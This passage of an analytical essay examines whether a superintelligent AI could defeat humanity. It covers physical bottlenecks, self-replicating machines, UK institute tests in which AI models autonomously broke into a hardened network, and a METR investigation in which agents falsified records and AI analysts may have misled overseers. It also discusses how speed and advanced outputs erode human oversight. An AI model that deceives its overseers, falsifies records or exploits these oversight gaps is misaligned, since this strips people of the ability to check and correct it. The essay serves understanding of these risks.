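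These results are closest to speed superintelligence, since people with the right skills could do the same work. They show that a model can carry out a long operation without waiting for a person. But the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Even a successful attack on a well-defended network would be far from a victory over humanity. If the attacker then wanted to build something physical, it would still have to wait for deliveries.

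### Methods that nobody foresaw

Bostrom's case for the danger of superintelligence relies on what he called "cognitive superpowers". In Karnofsky's summary, an AI with these could do its own research on building better AI, break into computers around the world, manipulate people and generate vast wealth. It could also develop advanced weapons and make plans no human would have thought of.

Some of these don't require better thinking. A large population of human-level AIs could earn a lot of money, and a fast human-level AI could find software weaknesses before anyone repaired them. In the experiments on persuasion, much of the AI's advantage came from how quickly it could write. Better thinking matters most for the plans and the new technology, because a person given more time or more colleagues might never come up with them.

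In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a mind much better than ours would defeat us with methods we can't foresee. Chess illustrates why someone might believe this without knowing the methods. A beginner who plays Stockfish can be sure of losing but can't say how. If he could predict its moves, he could play as well as it does. On this view, it isn't reassuring that nobody can describe a convincing way for AI to defeat humanity, because a better mind wouldn't be limited to ways that people can describe.

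A difference in ability is not enough to support the argument. In chess, both sides start with equal forces, and we have seen programs win thousands of games. An AI that starts without factories, land or legal rights may be more like a perfect player who loses because it started without a queen, though we don't know how large the AI's disadvantage would be. Superhuman ability can also have odd gaps. Go programs with such ability, for example, have lost to amateurs who used tricks. But the real world allows many more kinds of move than chess does, so a better mind may have more ways to surprise us.

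The best reply comes from *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), in which Fodor argues that an AI would need new technology to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and that new technology requires real tests, prototypes and production. He thinks simulations can't replace most of this work, because simulating most physical and social systems takes far too much computation. The AI would also need buildings, energy, raw materials and permits. It could ignore the law only once it was powerful enough to defy governments, and it would face all these delays before it became that powerful.

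A reader of Fodor's essay replied with an older scenario from Yudkowsky, in which a laboratory makes a small quantity of material to an AI's design. The material builds machines that build other machines, and within days the AI has advanced technology. Fodor answered that so little material would not be enough to compete with governments, and that larger quantities would require laboratories. The reader pointed out that anything that copies itself can grow quickly from almost nothing.

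The disagreement is over how long each doubling takes. A millionfold increase requires 20 doublings, which would take about half an hour at the 100 seconds per doubling that the reader thought possible, but 20 days at one doubling per day. Another reader doubted that the machines would survive contact with the microbes that already live everywhere. Inventors usually discover this kind of problem when the first version fails.

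A failed first attempt could warn people, if they noticed it and understood what it was. The need for experiments therefore makes a sudden defeat less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win a slower conflict. Fodor said that none of his obstacles was impossible to overcome, but that an AI could not overcome them in a few days. A better mind might also need fewer experiments, because it would choose them better and learn more from each.

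Experiments in software cause little delay. The UK institute's hardest network test so far, published in December 2026, simulated a well-protected company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, unlike the 32-step network, it had no deliberately planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier network tests.

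The models seem to differ more in quality than in speed. If Sol had only been slower, it should have succeeded at least occasionally when given enough time, though we would need to compare its budget with the others' to be sure. The newer Astra model was also faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

This is better thinking by the standard of earlier models, which is much lower than Bostrom's. Without a human team's results on the same network, nobody can say whether the models found anything that experts would have missed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that one run took just over five hours and the network had taken five months to design, build and secure. These times don't give a speed-up factor, because breaking into a network is a different job from building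 it.

The test was also easier than a real attack because there were no human defenders, the goal was narrow, and an error in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

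### What overseers lose

People who supervise a very fast system have less time to react. A security team that checks its alerts every morning could easily miss an entire 15-hour attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh advises dealing with weaknesses "within hours, not days". Institutions that test AI have the same problem. The UK institute spent five months preparing its hardest network, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

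Overseers can get this time back by making the AI wait for approval before it does anything important. If the AI runs at 100 times human speed, a ten-minute check is a wait of almost 17 hours in its own time. Anyone who skips the check has a much faster system. Vinge expected competition to undermine restrictions for this reason, arguing that rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would also make it clearly less capable than an unrestricted one.

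With a large number of agents, the difficulty is reading everything they have done. In METR's investigation of the July incident, three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person would need nearly 70 working years to read them all.

They could have read a random sample, which works well for finding common behaviour. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, apparently only in small tests. A sample of 100 transcripts would almost certainly include at least one of these. But it would have less than an 8% chance of including any particular transcript, such as the one from the agent that coordinated much of the work.

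The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. These produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and sometimes omitted the most important findings. While preparing one chart, an AI analyst missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysts had been deliberately misleading. METR still thought the AI analysts had made the investigation possible, because people could not have done it in the time available.

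More time and more readers would solve both of these problems. But if the AI's answers were too advanced for overseers to understand, overseers could not judge an answer even if they had a year to study it and could read all the reasoning behind it.

This loss would vary by field. In mathematics, a simple program can check a proof that no person could have found. In other fields, overseers could try a proposal on a small scale before adopting it, or ask a second AI to criticise it. But a small trial may not reveal effects that take years to appear, and the second AI may have the same blind spots as the first. The overseers would also have to decide which AI to believe, and the more persuasive one might be less accurate.

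The UK institute could tell that the models had succeeded because it had set them one definite goal. Such a result shows that a method works, but not what else it does. If a superintelligence designed a medicine that cured every patient in a trial, doctors could confirm the cure without understanding the drug. But they might be unable to tell whether the drug would cause harm ten years later, or whether the AI had chosen it for that reason.
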